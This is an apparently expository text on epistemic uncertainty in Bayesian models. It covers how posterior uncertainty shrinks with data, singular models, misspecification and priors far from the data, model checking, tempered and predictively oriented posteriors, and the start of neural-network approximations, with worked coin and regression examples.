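Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove the corresponding result for mutual information. Let y be the outcome we want to predict and y′ a new observation, possibly at a different input. Together, θ and y′ carry a certain amount of information about y, and we can count it in either order, starting with θ or starting with y′. Setting the two counts equal and rearranging gives

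I(y; θ|D) − I(y; θ|D, y′) = I(y; y′|D) − I(y; y′|θ, D)

where the second term on the left is an average over y′. The last term is zero, because the observations are independent once θ is known. The expected fall in epistemic uncertainty is therefore I(y; y′|D), the information that the new observation carries about the outcome we want to predict, and this is never negative. It is zero in Young's world of two locations, where labels from one location carry no information about labels from the other.

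Mutual information can also rise after a surprise, though the head in the last example lowers it slightly, from 0.061 to 0.060 bits. Suppose instead that the two-coin drawer holds nine 0.9 coins for every fair one. Before any toss, the mutual information is 0.062 bits. A tail makes the fair coin much more likely and raises the mutual information to 0.141 bits, while a head lowers it to 0.039. Tails has a 14% chance under the model, so the expected mutual information after the toss is 0.053 bits, which is below the initial 0.062.

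Fellaji and colleagues would ideally want a measure of epistemic uncertainty that never rises. They imagine a system that asks an expert to label only the examples it is uncertain about. If its uncertainty can rise, the system may discard an example as uninformative that it would have judged worth labelling after more training. They regard this as a fault, but exact Bayesian updating can produce it. In the drawer example it seems right, because another toss is more informative after an unexpected tail than it was before.

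The theorem also requires that the average be taken over the model's own predictions. If the coin that landed tails eight times is fair, heads and tails are equally likely on the next toss, and the expected variance after that toss is 0.0096, up from 0.0082. Fellaji and colleagues find neural networks whose epistemic uncertainty grows with more data, and they conclude that a poor approximation to the posterior is the only possible cause. A prior that does not match the world could also cause this growth.

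In linear regression with known noise, the posterior variance after the next measurement does not depend on the measured value, so it equals its average over the possible values and cannot rise.

While uncertainty falls on average, the forecast has no predictable direction. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. The average of the two, weighted by 2/3 and 1/3, is again 2/3. Probability theorists call a sequence with this property a martingale. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain its importance with a drug trial in which half the outcomes are known. If a Bayesian model fills in the missing outcomes from its own predictions, the forecast averaged over many such completions must stay the same, because invented outcomes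 add no information. A theorem by Joseph Doob also implies that, with probability one under the model, the forecast settles on a limit as real data accumulates.

A similar result holds for any loss function, not only for variance and entropy. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, measure epistemic uncertainty as the gap between the lowest expected loss achievable with the data and the lowest achievable if the parameters were known. This gap never grows with more data, because a forecaster can always ignore the extra observations. As before, the expected losses are averages over parameters drawn from the prior and data drawn from the model.

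### The rate of the fall

For models with a fixed number of parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes how fast the posterior narrows. It uses the *Fisher information*, a matrix that measures the average curvature of one observation's log-likelihood at the true parameter setting θ*. When the curvature is greater, each observation does more to rule out nearby settings.

The theorem needs several conditions. The data must consist of independent draws from the model at θ*, and the likelihood must change smoothly with θ. The Fisher information matrix must be invertible, so that moving θ* slightly in any direction changes the predictions. The data must eventually distinguish θ* from settings further away, and the prior density must be continuous and positive around θ*. Then, as the number of observations n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood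 estimate, with covariance

F⁻¹/n

where F is the Fisher information matrix.

The posterior approaches a normal distribution because the log-posterior is the log-prior plus a sum of n log-likelihood terms. Near its peak, this smooth function is close to a parabola, and a parabola on the log scale is a normal distribution. Its curvature grows in proportion to n, while the prior's contribution stays fixed and becomes negligible. For a coin, the Fisher information F is 1/(θ(1−θ)), so the variance should approach θ(1−θ)/n. With a uniform prior, the exact variance is m(1−m)/(n+3), where m is the posterior mean, and this matches θ(1−θ)/n when n is large.

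The epistemic variance of the mean prediction is approximately gᵀF⁻¹g/n, where g lists the slopes of that prediction with respect to each parameter. Ten times as much data therefore cuts this variance to a tenth and the standard deviation to about a third.

A coin that always lands heads violates the conditions because its θ* is 1, the edge of the range. After n heads with a uniform prior, the posterior concentrates near 1 but never becomes normal in shape. Its variance is (n+1)/((n+2)²(n+3)), which falls roughly as 1/n².

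The number of parameters matters as well. In linear regression with d weights and a flat prior, the epistemic variance averaged over the training inputs is exactly σ²d/n. For the line through five points, it was σ²(1/5 + x²/10), which averages to 0.4σ², or two weights divided by five measurements. Fellaji and colleagues give a version for a normal prior with variance σ₀² on each weight. If the features are uncorrelated and have a mean square of one, the epistemic variance is

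d / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²),

which rises with the number of weights and falls with the number of observations.

A similar rate holds for mutual information. The *log loss* of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. Xu and Raginsky show that when the true parameters come from the prior, the mutual information averaged over data sets equals the best forecast's excess log loss over that of a forecaster who knows θ. In smooth models, n observations provide a total of about (d/2) log n of information about the parameters. Each observation provides no more on average than the one before, so the next one provides about d/(2n), the rate at which the total is growing. The excess log loss is therefore at most about d/(2n). Xu and Raginsky obtain a weaker general bound, of order √(d/n), for the proportion of wrong guesses about a label.

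### When different parameters give the same predictions

For a neural network with more weights than training examples, d/(2n) would exceed one half, which is little reassurance. But the weights are often redundant, so the weight count overstates how much there is to learn.

The simplest example is the model y = abx + noise, where a and b are both unknown. The pairs a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 give the same predictions at every input, so the data can determine only the product ab. The likelihood is constant along a curve of pairs with the same product, so the Fisher information matrix cannot be inverted and the Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not apply. With more data, the posterior concentrates around the curve with the correct product, but not around a single point on it.

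Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, gives a rate that covers such models. It concerns the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the true distribution and the forecast, which is the forecast's expected excess log loss and is zero only if the two are identical. Averaged over data sets, this error is approximately

λ/n

for a constant λ that depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution. Where the Bernstein–von Mises conditions hold, λ = d/2.

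λ measures how quickly the prior probability of good parameter settings, those whose predictions have a divergence from the truth below some small ε, shrinks as ε shrinks. This probability shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ. If many settings predict well, it shrinks slowly, and λ is small. When all d parameters matter, the divergence grows with the square of the distance from θ*, so the good settings fill a ball with a radius proportional to √ε. The ball's volume is proportional to ε to the power d/2, so λ is d/2. In the model with weights a and b, the good settings form a strip along the curve with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2 although there are two weights.

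The formal definition of λ uses the function ζ(z) = ∫ K(θ)ᶻ p(θ) dθ, where K(θ) is the divergence from the truth to the predictions of θ. The largest z at which ζ becomes infinite is −λ. If the true slope is zero and a and b have uniform priors between 0 and 1, K is proportional to (ab)². Without the constant, the integral is 1/(2z+1)², which becomes infinite at z = −1/2, so again λ = 1/2.

Watanabe checked the rate on a linear network with six inputs, six outputs and one hidden layer, using 25 data sets of 500 examples each. The true process needed three hidden units.

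| Hidden units | Weights | Error predicted by λ/n | Measured error | d/(2n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 72 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.072 |

Doubling the number of weights raised the measured error by less than a quarter. With one or two hidden units, the network could not represent the true process, and the error was above 3.

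The proof assumes that the parameter space is bounded, that the divergence has a convergent power series, and that some parameter setting describes the true process. The result applies only in the limit of large n. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) develops a version of the theory for finite samples.

A rate for the error does not by itself give a rate for the width of the forecast. Rosso and colleagues point out that the usual 1/n guarantee for epistemic uncertainty fails in overparametrized networks, and they connect Watanabe's error to total uncertainty only for linear models. Watanabe also proves a link between error and how much individual parameter settings disagree. This disagreement is measured by the settings' average log loss on the training data minus the log loss of the averaged forecast on the same data. For large n, the averaged forecast's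 expected loss on new data exceeds its training loss by twice this difference.

This result does not require the truth to come from the prior, so disagreement is still meaningful when the prior is poorly chosen. In the experiment with six hidden units, the error estimated this way averaged 0.031, against a measured 0.035. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.010 across data sets, so any single estimate is rough. The result also requires new data to come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not apply to unfamiliar inputs.

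Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, analyzes uncertainty about the weights themselves in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Swapping two hidden units leaves the network's function the same. If the network has more units than it needs, several can also jointly compute what one unit could compute alone. For example, a unit can be replaced by two copies, one with all its weights multiplied by √c and the other with all its weights multiplied by √(1−c). Together they produce the original output for any c between 0 and 1. The sum of squared weights also stays the same, so a normal prior gives the weights the same density for every c. However much data arrives, c stays uncertain, and Rügamer derives its limiting distribution.

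In Rügamer's simulations, the true network had five hidden units and the training sets ranged from 64 to 16,384 examples. When the fitted network also had five units, its predictions converged to the true function as the training set grew. The variance of its weights stayed constant when calculated across all orderings of the units, but vanished within a single ordering. Wider networks, with up to 40 units, divided the computation among their units in close agreement with the theory.

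Rügamer counts this remaining variance as epistemic uncertainty and concludes that epistemic uncertainty need not vanish with data. The remaining variance can be ignored for prediction, since all these settings give the same forecast and both the variance of the mean prediction and the mutual information go to zero. It matters for methods that use the weights directly. In an experiment on continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, it distorted estimates of which weights were important and made later updates too restrictive.

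Parameter settings that make the same predictions at the training inputs are a problem only if their predictions differ elsewhere. For example, measuring a line only at x = 0 leaves its slope unknown. Some of the freedom left in a large network's weights may be of this kind, and then the uncertainty at unfamiliar inputs comes from the prior and does not shrink with more data at the same training inputs.

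### Why the wider forecast is better

A plug-in prediction and a predictive distribution both approach the truth as data accumulates, so the difference between them matters only while data is limited. John Aitchison compared them in 1975, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth as the loss. George, Liang and Xu restate two of the results in *Improved Minimax Predictive Densities Under Kullback-Leibler Loss* (2006).

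If the true parameters come from the prior, no forecast has a lower average log loss than the predictive distribution p(y|D), because the next observation y follows that distribution given the data D. The expected log loss of a forecast q is higher than that of p(y|D) by the KL divergence from p(y|D) to q, which is positive unless the two are the same.

Aitchison's other result does not depend on the prior being right. Take n readings with known noise variance σ² and an unknown mean μ. Consider normal forecasts centred on the average reading, with variance vσ², where we are free to choose v. The divergence from the true distribution to such a forecast, averaged over the possible sets of readings, is

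½[log v + (1 + 1/n)/v − 1].

Kuboki (1993), in *Inferential Distributions for Non-Bayesian Predictive Fit*, uses this formula to compare forecasts of different widths. The 1/n comes from the average squared distance between the sample mean and μ, which is σ²/n whatever μ is. The plug-in prediction has v = 1 and an expected loss of 1/(2n). The predictive distribution under a flat prior has v = 1 + 1/n and an expected loss of ½ log(1 + 1/n), which is always smaller. Differentiating the formula shows that v = 1 + 1/n minimizes the expected loss. A narrower forecast loses too much when the sample mean is far from μ, and a wider one gives too much probability to outcomes that rarely happen.

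The loss of ½ log(1 + 1/n) is also the mutual information between the next reading and μ, because it equals the entropy of the predictive distribution minus the entropy of the noise. So in this model, the epistemic uncertainty equals the expected loss from not knowing μ, for every value of μ.

When the noise is known, the Bayesian prediction's expected loss is only about 1/(4n²) lower than the plug-in's. The gain is much larger when the noise is also unknown and the predictive distribution is a Student t. The table gives expected losses in natural-log units.

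| Readings | Plug-in, known noise | Predictive, known noise | Plug-in, unknown noise | Predictive, unknown noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.144 | Infinite | 0.397 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.565 | 0.219 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.150 | 0.104 |
| 30 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0.034 |

With three readings, the plug-in prediction has infinite expected loss because the readings sometimes lie so close together that the prediction gives almost no probability to the next reading.

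When each reading has three or more components with separate unknown means, George and colleagues show that certain priors favouring means near a chosen point never have a higher expected loss than the flat prior, and have a lower one for some true means. These priors change the centre and shape of the forecast as well as its width.

Shalizi (2026, *Predictive Distributions in Statistics*, a page of notes) does not believe that a prior represents anyone's real initial uncertainty, and sees no obvious reason why the extra spread of a Bayesian forecast should be right before data is plentiful. Aitchison's calculation answers this objection for a normal mean, because the extra width is right whatever the true mean is. Most models have no such result, so the case for the extra width rests on averaging over the prior.

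### When posterior variance equals the error

If the true parameters θ* come from the prior and the data comes from the likelihood at θ*, the posterior variance at an input equals the average squared error of the model's estimate of the true mean there. This holds even though the model has no access to the error itself.

Let f(θ) be the mean prediction at some input under parameters θ, and let m be its posterior average given the data D. Imagine repeating the whole process many times, with new true parameters each time, and keeping only the runs that produce exactly the data D. By Bayes' rule, the true parameters in those runs follow the posterior. Therefore

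E[(f(θ*) − m)²|D] = E[(f(θ) − m)²|D] = Var(f(θ)|D).

The left side is the average squared error of the model's estimate, and the right side is the epistemic variance that the model can calculate. Xu and Raginsky obtain the same equality averaged over data sets.

In the original two-coin drawer, the forecast after two heads is 0.81. The squared error is 0.093 if the coin is fair and 0.009 if it is biased. The posterior-weighted average of these errors is 0.029, the same as the disagreement term. If the drawer holds nine fair coins for every biased one but the model keeps its equal prior, it still calculates 0.029. The coin is then fair in about 74% of the runs that begin with two heads, so the average squared error is 0.071, about two and a half times what the model calculates.

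Even with the right prior, the equality can fail for a particular true parameter value. The next table shows averages over many sets of ten tosses for a model with a uniform prior.

| True chance of heads | Average posterior variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0179 | 0.0174 |
| 0.9 | 0.0102 | 0.0107 |
| 1 | 0.0059 | 0.0069 |
| Any value from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.0139 | 0.0139 |

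The model's estimate of its own error is slightly too high for a fair coin and too low for a coin that always lands heads. The two columns agree only in the last row, where the true chances of heads are drawn from the prior.

When the condition holds, the equality can be used to decide which predictions to trust. It applies to each data set and each input separately, so an input with four times the epistemic variance of another also has four times the expected squared error. The proof does not require the input to resemble the training data.

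But the condition is hard to check for inputs far from the data. In the Gaussian-process example with a single measurement, the epistemic variance at a distance of 2 depended on the length ℓ. Each ℓ gives a variance equal to the average squared error for functions drawn from the prior with that ℓ, but one measurement gives almost no evidence about which prior the real function resembles.

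## When the model or the prior is wrong

Epistemic variance equals the average squared error of an estimate only if the true parameters come from the prior. Under *misspecification*, no parameter setting of the model describes the process that produced the data, so the prior gives the truth no weight. A prior can also include the truth but distribute its weight badly. Either problem can make a forecast narrow and badly wrong. Enough data near an input will usually correct a bad prior there, but it cannot correct misspecification, and predictions far from the data still depend on the prior.

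### Converging on the nearest wrong answer

Suppose we apply the two-coin model, which allows only a fair coin and a 0.9 coin, to a coin whose chance of heads is 0.7. Before any toss the forecast is 0.70, which is right by luck. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the posterior odds are about 1,260 to 1 in favour of the fair coin. The forecast has worsened to 0.50, yet the disagreement term, which measures epistemic uncertainty, has dropped from 0.040 to 0.0001.

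Each observation multiplies the odds between two parameter settings by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to it. Over many observations, the average logarithm of that ratio approaches the difference between the two settings' Kullback–Leibler divergences from the truth. Both coins' probabilities are off by 0.2, but the divergence is 0.082 for the fair coin and 0.154 for the other, which gives tails only a 10% chance when the true rate is 30%. The odds for the fair coin therefore grow without limit, by about 7% per toss on average.

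The same argument applies to models with continuous parameters, where the posterior normally concentrates on the setting θ* with the smallest divergence from the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that several settings can be equally close, in which case the posterior need not converge. In an example from Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, the model allows only two chances of heads, 0.2 and 0.8, but the real coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses, there is a 37% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by ten or more. If they do, the odds for one of the two wrong values are over a million to one, and which value it is depends on luck. The gap between heads and tails keeps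 returning to zero, so the favoured value keeps changing.

When there is a single nearest setting, the posterior's width can still be wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior still approaches a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate, with covariance

V⁻¹/n

where V is the curvature of the divergence at θ*. Over repeated data sets, however, the estimate itself varies around θ* with covariance

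V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n

where J is the covariance matrix of the slopes of one observation's log-likelihood. If the model is right, V and J both equal the Fisher information and the two formulas agree. Otherwise they can differ by any amount in either direction.

One example is a normal model that assumes the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, the model's 95% interval for the mean contains the true mean only 49% of the time. If it is 0.5, the interval contains the true mean more than 99.9% of the time. Sample size doesn't change this coverage, because the interval's width and the estimate's actual error shrink at the same rate. The 95% prediction interval for a new reading has the same coverage.

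### A straight line through a curve

Now suppose the data follow y = x² plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. We fit a straight line, with a flat prior on its weights, and estimate the noise from the data. The curve is symmetric about x = 0, so the best slope is zero. The best height is the average of x² over the range, which is 1/3. At x = 3 the line therefore predicts about 0.33, but the true value is 9.

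The line's errors come from the noise and from the curve's departure from 1/3. The variance of x² over the range is 1/5 − 1/9 = 0.089, so the estimated noise variance approaches 0.01 + 0.089 = 0.099, or a standard deviation of s = 0.31. The formula for straight lines then gives an error bar of about s√(1 + 28/n) at x = 3.

| Measurements | Average forecast at x = 3 | Error bar | Distance to the truth, in error bars |
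|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 13 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 27 |
| Unlimited | 0.33 | 0.31 | 28 |

The forecast stays about as wrong as it was with ten points, but the error bar halves. With unlimited data, the error bar contains only the estimated noise, and the epistemic term, the uncertainty that more data could reduce, is zero.

The same model does better within the range of the data. Grünwald and van Ommen call a model reliable if its expected squared error matches its actual squared error on average, and they show that the nearest linear model is reliable in this sense when the noise variance is free. So the 0.31 is correct as an average over inputs between −1 and 1, but the real root-mean-square error varies with the input. It is 0.35 at x = 0, 0.10 at x = 0.58, where the line crosses the curve, and 0.67 at x = 1. A user who checked only average calibration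 on test inputs from this range would find the stated error sizes correct and get no warning about x = 3.

Replacing V⁻¹ with V⁻¹JV⁻¹ does not help much here. If the inputs are random draws from the range, the slope varies about 1.5 times as much as the posterior variance indicates. With 1,000 measurements, correcting this would raise the error bar at x = 3 only from 0.319 to 0.321. The corrected formula measures uncertainty about which line is nearest to the truth, but even that line is far from the truth at x = 3.

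### Far from the data, the prior decides

A prior can also make a model confidently wrong at unfamiliar inputs. In regression with fixed features, the predictive variance is σ² + φ(x)ᵀSφ(x), where σ² is the noise variance and S is the posterior covariance of the weights. The second term is the epistemic uncertainty. If every feature is a bump that fades to zero away from its centre, then φ(x) is close to zero far from all the bumps, and so is the second term. The predictive variance there falls to about σ², even though there is no data nearby.

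If a model has a single bump, exp(−x²/2), whose weight has a prior variance of 1, then after one measurement at x = 0 with a noise variance of 0.1, its epistemic variance is 0.09 at the measurement, 0.03 at a distance of 1 and 0.002 at a distance of 2. With the same noise and measurement, the Gaussian process's variance rises towards its prior value of 1 with distance from the measurement. We cannot tell from the data which is right, because the difference comes entirely from the priors.

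Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005), in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, found this fault in a popular method. The relevance vector machine usually places a bump at every training input and then discards most of them to save computation. Under its prior, the function is therefore flat wherever there are no training points, which few people would assume deliberately. The fault can also occur with features that don't fade. In one of their examples the features grow without limit, yet the error bars still fail to widen properly away from the data, because the few remaining features leave the function very little freedom once the data has fixed their weights.

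Their repair adds one bump, centred on whatever input the user asks about, with a prior variance equal to the variance of the observed outputs. They compared it with a full Gaussian process on Boston house prices and a simulated robot arm.

| Method | House prices: squared error | House prices: log loss | Robot arm: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance vector machine | 0.138 | 0.469 | −1.22 |
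| With the extra bump | 0.135 | 0.408 | −1.33 |
| Gaussian process | 0.092 | 0.219 | −1.74 |

On house prices, the extra bump hardly changed the squared error, so log loss improved mostly because the widths were better. The Gaussian process did better still on every measure. The repair needs the whole training set at prediction time, which removes the computational advantage that made the method attractive. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela offer it more as an argument than as a practical tool.

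D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that neural networks have this problem too, despite their flexibility, even with a correctly specified model and an exact posterior. They begin with a model that contains only two functions, which differ at every input. Once data from a small region has settled which function is right, the epistemic uncertainty is zero everywhere, including at *out-of-distribution* inputs, those unlike the training data. Epistemic uncertainty can be used to detect such inputs only if the posterior contains functions that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere, which depends on the prior over functions.

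In a network, that prior follows from the architecture and the prior on the weights. An infinitely wide network with suitably scaled random weights is a Gaussian process, so D'Angelo and Henning could compute its posterior exactly. They trained several such models on two clusters of points. With the standard kernel, whose covariance depends only on the distance between inputs, uncertainty was low in the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel derived from a ReLU network, the most common kind of network, uncertainty followed the data much less closely. That kernel's prior variance changes from input to input, and they found no way to relate its covariances to distance. Networks with cosine units behaved much like the standard kernel. Results were similar for finite networks, whose posteriors they sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method. In another test, two versions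 of a network that differed only in the scale of the weight prior both fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from it was very different.

These are small problems, chosen so that exact or nearly exact answers were available. The paper's test on images is weaker evidence. A ReLU model trained to separate pairs of handwritten digits was much more uncertain about its most uncertain test digit than about its least uncertain picture of clothing, which shows only that the two groups' uncertainties overlap.

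A prior that keeps forecasts wide away from the data can also make them too wide. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with the standard kernel and with a periodic kernel, which assumes a repeating pattern. The periodic kernel had the lower test error (0.014 against 0.029, though with wide margins of error) and explained the training data better, but its forecasts stayed narrow far outside the data. Those narrow forecasts are correct if the pattern continues, and widening them would then discard knowledge. If the pattern stops at the edge of the data, they are as bad as the line's forecast at x = 3.

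Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model that learns steering angles from recordings of human drivers. Because the drivers stay on the road, hypotheses that differ only in the steering angles they predict off the road fit the recordings equally well.

### What no error bar includes

Some critics conclude that error bars of this kind offer less assurance than they appear to. *Unimaginative Uncertainty* (Recht, 2026), a blog post for a graduate seminar on forecasting, argues that the probability in a prediction interval is "dependent on an unverifiable chain of modeling decisions", and that nobody can attach a further error bar to those decisions. Recht remarks that a good engineer just doubles the error bars. The post discusses a paper in which the economist Charles Manski urges governments to publish intervals with their forecasts.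 Manski lists many sources of uncertainty, but Recht thinks only a couple can be quantified. In Recht's view, people want to know what to do if the forecaster's story is wrong, and they can't learn that from an interval that assumes the story is right.

Doubling the error bars would not fix the straight line's prediction, since the truth at x = 3 would still be about 14 error bars away. But "unverifiable" is too strong for the whole chain. A forecaster who checks the straight line against the data between −1 and 1 will find the mistake. There is no data at x = 3, so I think Recht's description is accurate there.

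Some of this criticism comes from statisticians who use Bayesian methods themselves. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, divides scientific inference into estimation, which takes the model as given, and criticism, which checks whether the model fits. Box holds that Bayes' theorem completely solves estimation, but that the posterior contains no information about whether the model is adequate. For criticism, Box uses the predictive distribution of the whole data set, computed before the data arrives.

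In one of Box's examples, ten trials share an unknown success rate, whose prior is a beta distribution with a mean of 0.2 and a weight equal to 20 earlier trials. The beta-binomial formula gives the probability of each possible number of successes. Three successes have a probability of 17%, and about half of all data sets would be at least as improbable, so nothing looks wrong. If there were eight successes instead, the probability of a count at least that improbable would be about 0.0013, which suggests that the prior or some other assumption is wrong. But the posterior for the success rate would still look ordinary, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.088, almost the same as the prior's 0.087.

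### Checking the model against the data

Box's check uses the prior, so a very vague prior makes it weak. Many Bayesians use a *posterior predictive check* instead. They fit the model, simulate new data sets from it, and compare some feature of the simulated data with the same feature of the real data.

For the straight line, a suitable feature is the average output in the outer half of the range minus the average in the inner half. In data simulated from the fitted line, this difference averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 for 100 points. In the real data it is about 0.5, or eight standard deviations from zero, which is enough to reject the line.

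*Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes a similar check for newer methods that use no explicit prior and derive their uncertainty from a rule for generating future observations. These methods can recover the right quantity but give it the wrong error bar. On real data, a rule built on regression with normal noise failed to reproduce features that a rule with Student t noise reproduced. The risk is greatest for extreme quantiles, where the result depends heavily on the shape of the rule's tails.

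This kind of check can show that a model is wrong, but it doesn't supply a better one, and it detects faults only in the features we choose to compare. For example, the average output over the whole range matches the straight line perfectly, so comparing averages wouldn't reveal that the line is wrong. Data between −1 and 1 also can't test an assumption that matters only at x = 3.

### Richer models

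When a check fails, the natural next step is to enlarge the model. Adding an x² term lets the model represent the true curve, and the forecast at x = 3 is then 9 on average. But the problem gives no rule for when to stop adding terms. The next table gives the forecast at x = 3 after 1,000 measurements, with a flat prior on all the weights.

| Highest power of x | Average forecast | Error bar |
|---|---|---|
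| 1 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 9 | 3.1 |

The last three models are all correctly specified, and their forecasts are almost the same between −1 and 1. At x = 3 their error bars differ by a factor of more than twenty, because each successive model allows more curves that fit the data but diverge beyond it. The quadratic model's narrow error bar is right only if the real process has no higher powers. Suppose it also had a term 0.01x⁴. With 1,000 measurements, that coefficient would be about a quarter of its standard error, far too small to notice. Yet the true value at x = 3 would be about 0.73 away from the quadratic's average forecast, more than five error bars.

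A richer model can replace a confident error with a suitably wide forecast, but only if its prior allows for the right kinds of departure from the simpler model. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows that even models with infinitely many parameters concentrate near the closest available distribution when the truth lies outside the prior's support.

Enlarging the wrong part of a model can do harm. In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment, the output was a weighted sum of four inputs plus noise, and the Bayesian model averaged over linear regressions with up to 50 inputs. Half of the data points, chosen by coin flips, had all inputs and the output set to exactly zero. These points lie on the true regression function, but they break the model's assumption that the noise is the same everywhere. The posterior moved towards regressions with many irrelevant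 inputs. Up to about 100 observations, its squared error was roughly three times that of the best linear model, and its errors were larger than it predicted. When the regressions could have up to 100 inputs, the predictions needed many more observations to recover. The extra inputs did no harm when the noise assumption was correct.

This result qualifies the rule that the posterior ends up at the nearest setting. The best linear model was in the family and had a reasonable prior weight, yet the posterior took far longer to concentrate on it than it would have under a correct model. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they deliberately chose data to cause this problem, and say more study is needed to learn whether it also happens with real data.

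### Giving the data less weight

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

p(θ|D) ∝ p(D|θ)^η p(θ)

With η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 0 the data has no effect. Values in between give a *tempered posterior*, which treats n observations roughly as if there were ηn of them. To choose η, their method, SafeBayes, predicts each observation from the ones before it. It keeps the η that gives the lowest average loss for individual parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. This penalizes a posterior that spreads its weight over settings that predict badly individually, even if their averaged prediction is good.

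In the experiment with the zero points, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data to reach a given error as it did under the correct model, as expected when half the points carry little information. It was far less overconfident than ordinary Bayes. Choosing η by standard Bayesian means failed badly, so η has to be chosen by a criterion from outside Bayes' rule. The theory supporting SafeBayes requires a bound on how much the probabilities under different settings can differ, and normal regression doesn't satisfy this requirement.

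Tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power η, has little effect on predictions once the posterior has concentrated. For a normal mean with known noise, the predictive variance is σ²(1 + 1/(ηn)), so with 100 readings, halving η from 1 raises it only from 1.01σ² to 1.02σ². *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that when the posterior concentrates, the predictive distribution approaches the plug-in prediction for every fixed η above zero, whether or not the model is right. If the model is wrong, even its closest fit is not calibrated, so the tempered forecast isn't either. η can matter a good deal in small samples, and the paper's conditions do not cover Bayesian neural networks.

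In the straight-line example, tempering does little to make up for the missing curve. With 1,000 measurements and the noise held at its estimate, η = 0.1 widens the error bar at x = 3 only from 0.32 to 0.36. Matching the actual error would take η ≈ 0.00004, at which all 1,000 measurements together would count for less than a twentieth of one. Because a single exponent weakens the data everywhere, including where the data is good, the error bar at x = 0 would then be about 1.7, even though the true curve in that region stays between 0 and 1.

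### Keeping several wrong settings

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) defines a posterior that minimizes the loss of the forecast averaged over parameter settings, with a penalty for moving far from the prior. Ordinary Bayes, as data accumulates, comes to minimize the average loss of the individual settings instead, which favours putting all the weight on the best one. The new posterior still concentrates on one setting if that setting is true, but if none is, it can stay spread over several however much data arrives.

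This method works for the coin with a 0.7 chance of heads, where ordinary Bayes settles on the fair coin and forecasts 0.5. The new posterior approaches equal weights on the fair coin and the 0.9 coin, so its forecast approaches the correct value of 0.7. The disagreement term stays at 0.040 because more tosses can no longer reduce it, and it now indicates that no single setting fits.

This is almost the opposite of SafeBayes, which is designed to avoid mixtures of settings that predict badly alone. Grünwald and van Ommen want good estimates of the mean and of the squared error, and they agree that standard Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about log loss. The newer method is meant to improve the whole predictive distribution. It also gives up Bayes' rule for updating, since there is no simple way to get the new posterior from the old one and the latest observation.

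Its weights still depend on how well mixtures predict the observed data. It could mix lines that each follow part of x² between −1 and 1, and the forecast at x = 3 would probably be much wider than the single line's. But the steepest tangent to the curve in that range has a slope of 2 and reaches only 5 at x = 3, where the curve reaches 9.

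## Neural networks and approximations to the posterior

Nobody can compute the average over a neural network's parameter settings exactly, so the forecast depends on the approximation to the posterior as well as on the model and the prior. A poor approximation can leave out disagreement between parameter settings that should widen the forecast where data is scarce, or include disagreement that the data has already ruled out.

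### Why the integral has no formula

The posterior for the straight-line model is normal because its logarithm is quadratic in the weights. In a neural network, a layer's weights multiply the previous layer's outputs, which have passed through a nonlinear function, so the log-posterior is not quadratic and the integral over the weights has no closed form.

Computing the posterior by brute force is impractical even for small networks. With only twenty weights, a grid of ten values per weight requires 10²⁰ evaluations. Drawing weights at random from the prior also fails, because almost every draw fits the data so badly that it contributes practically nothing to the estimate of the posterior.

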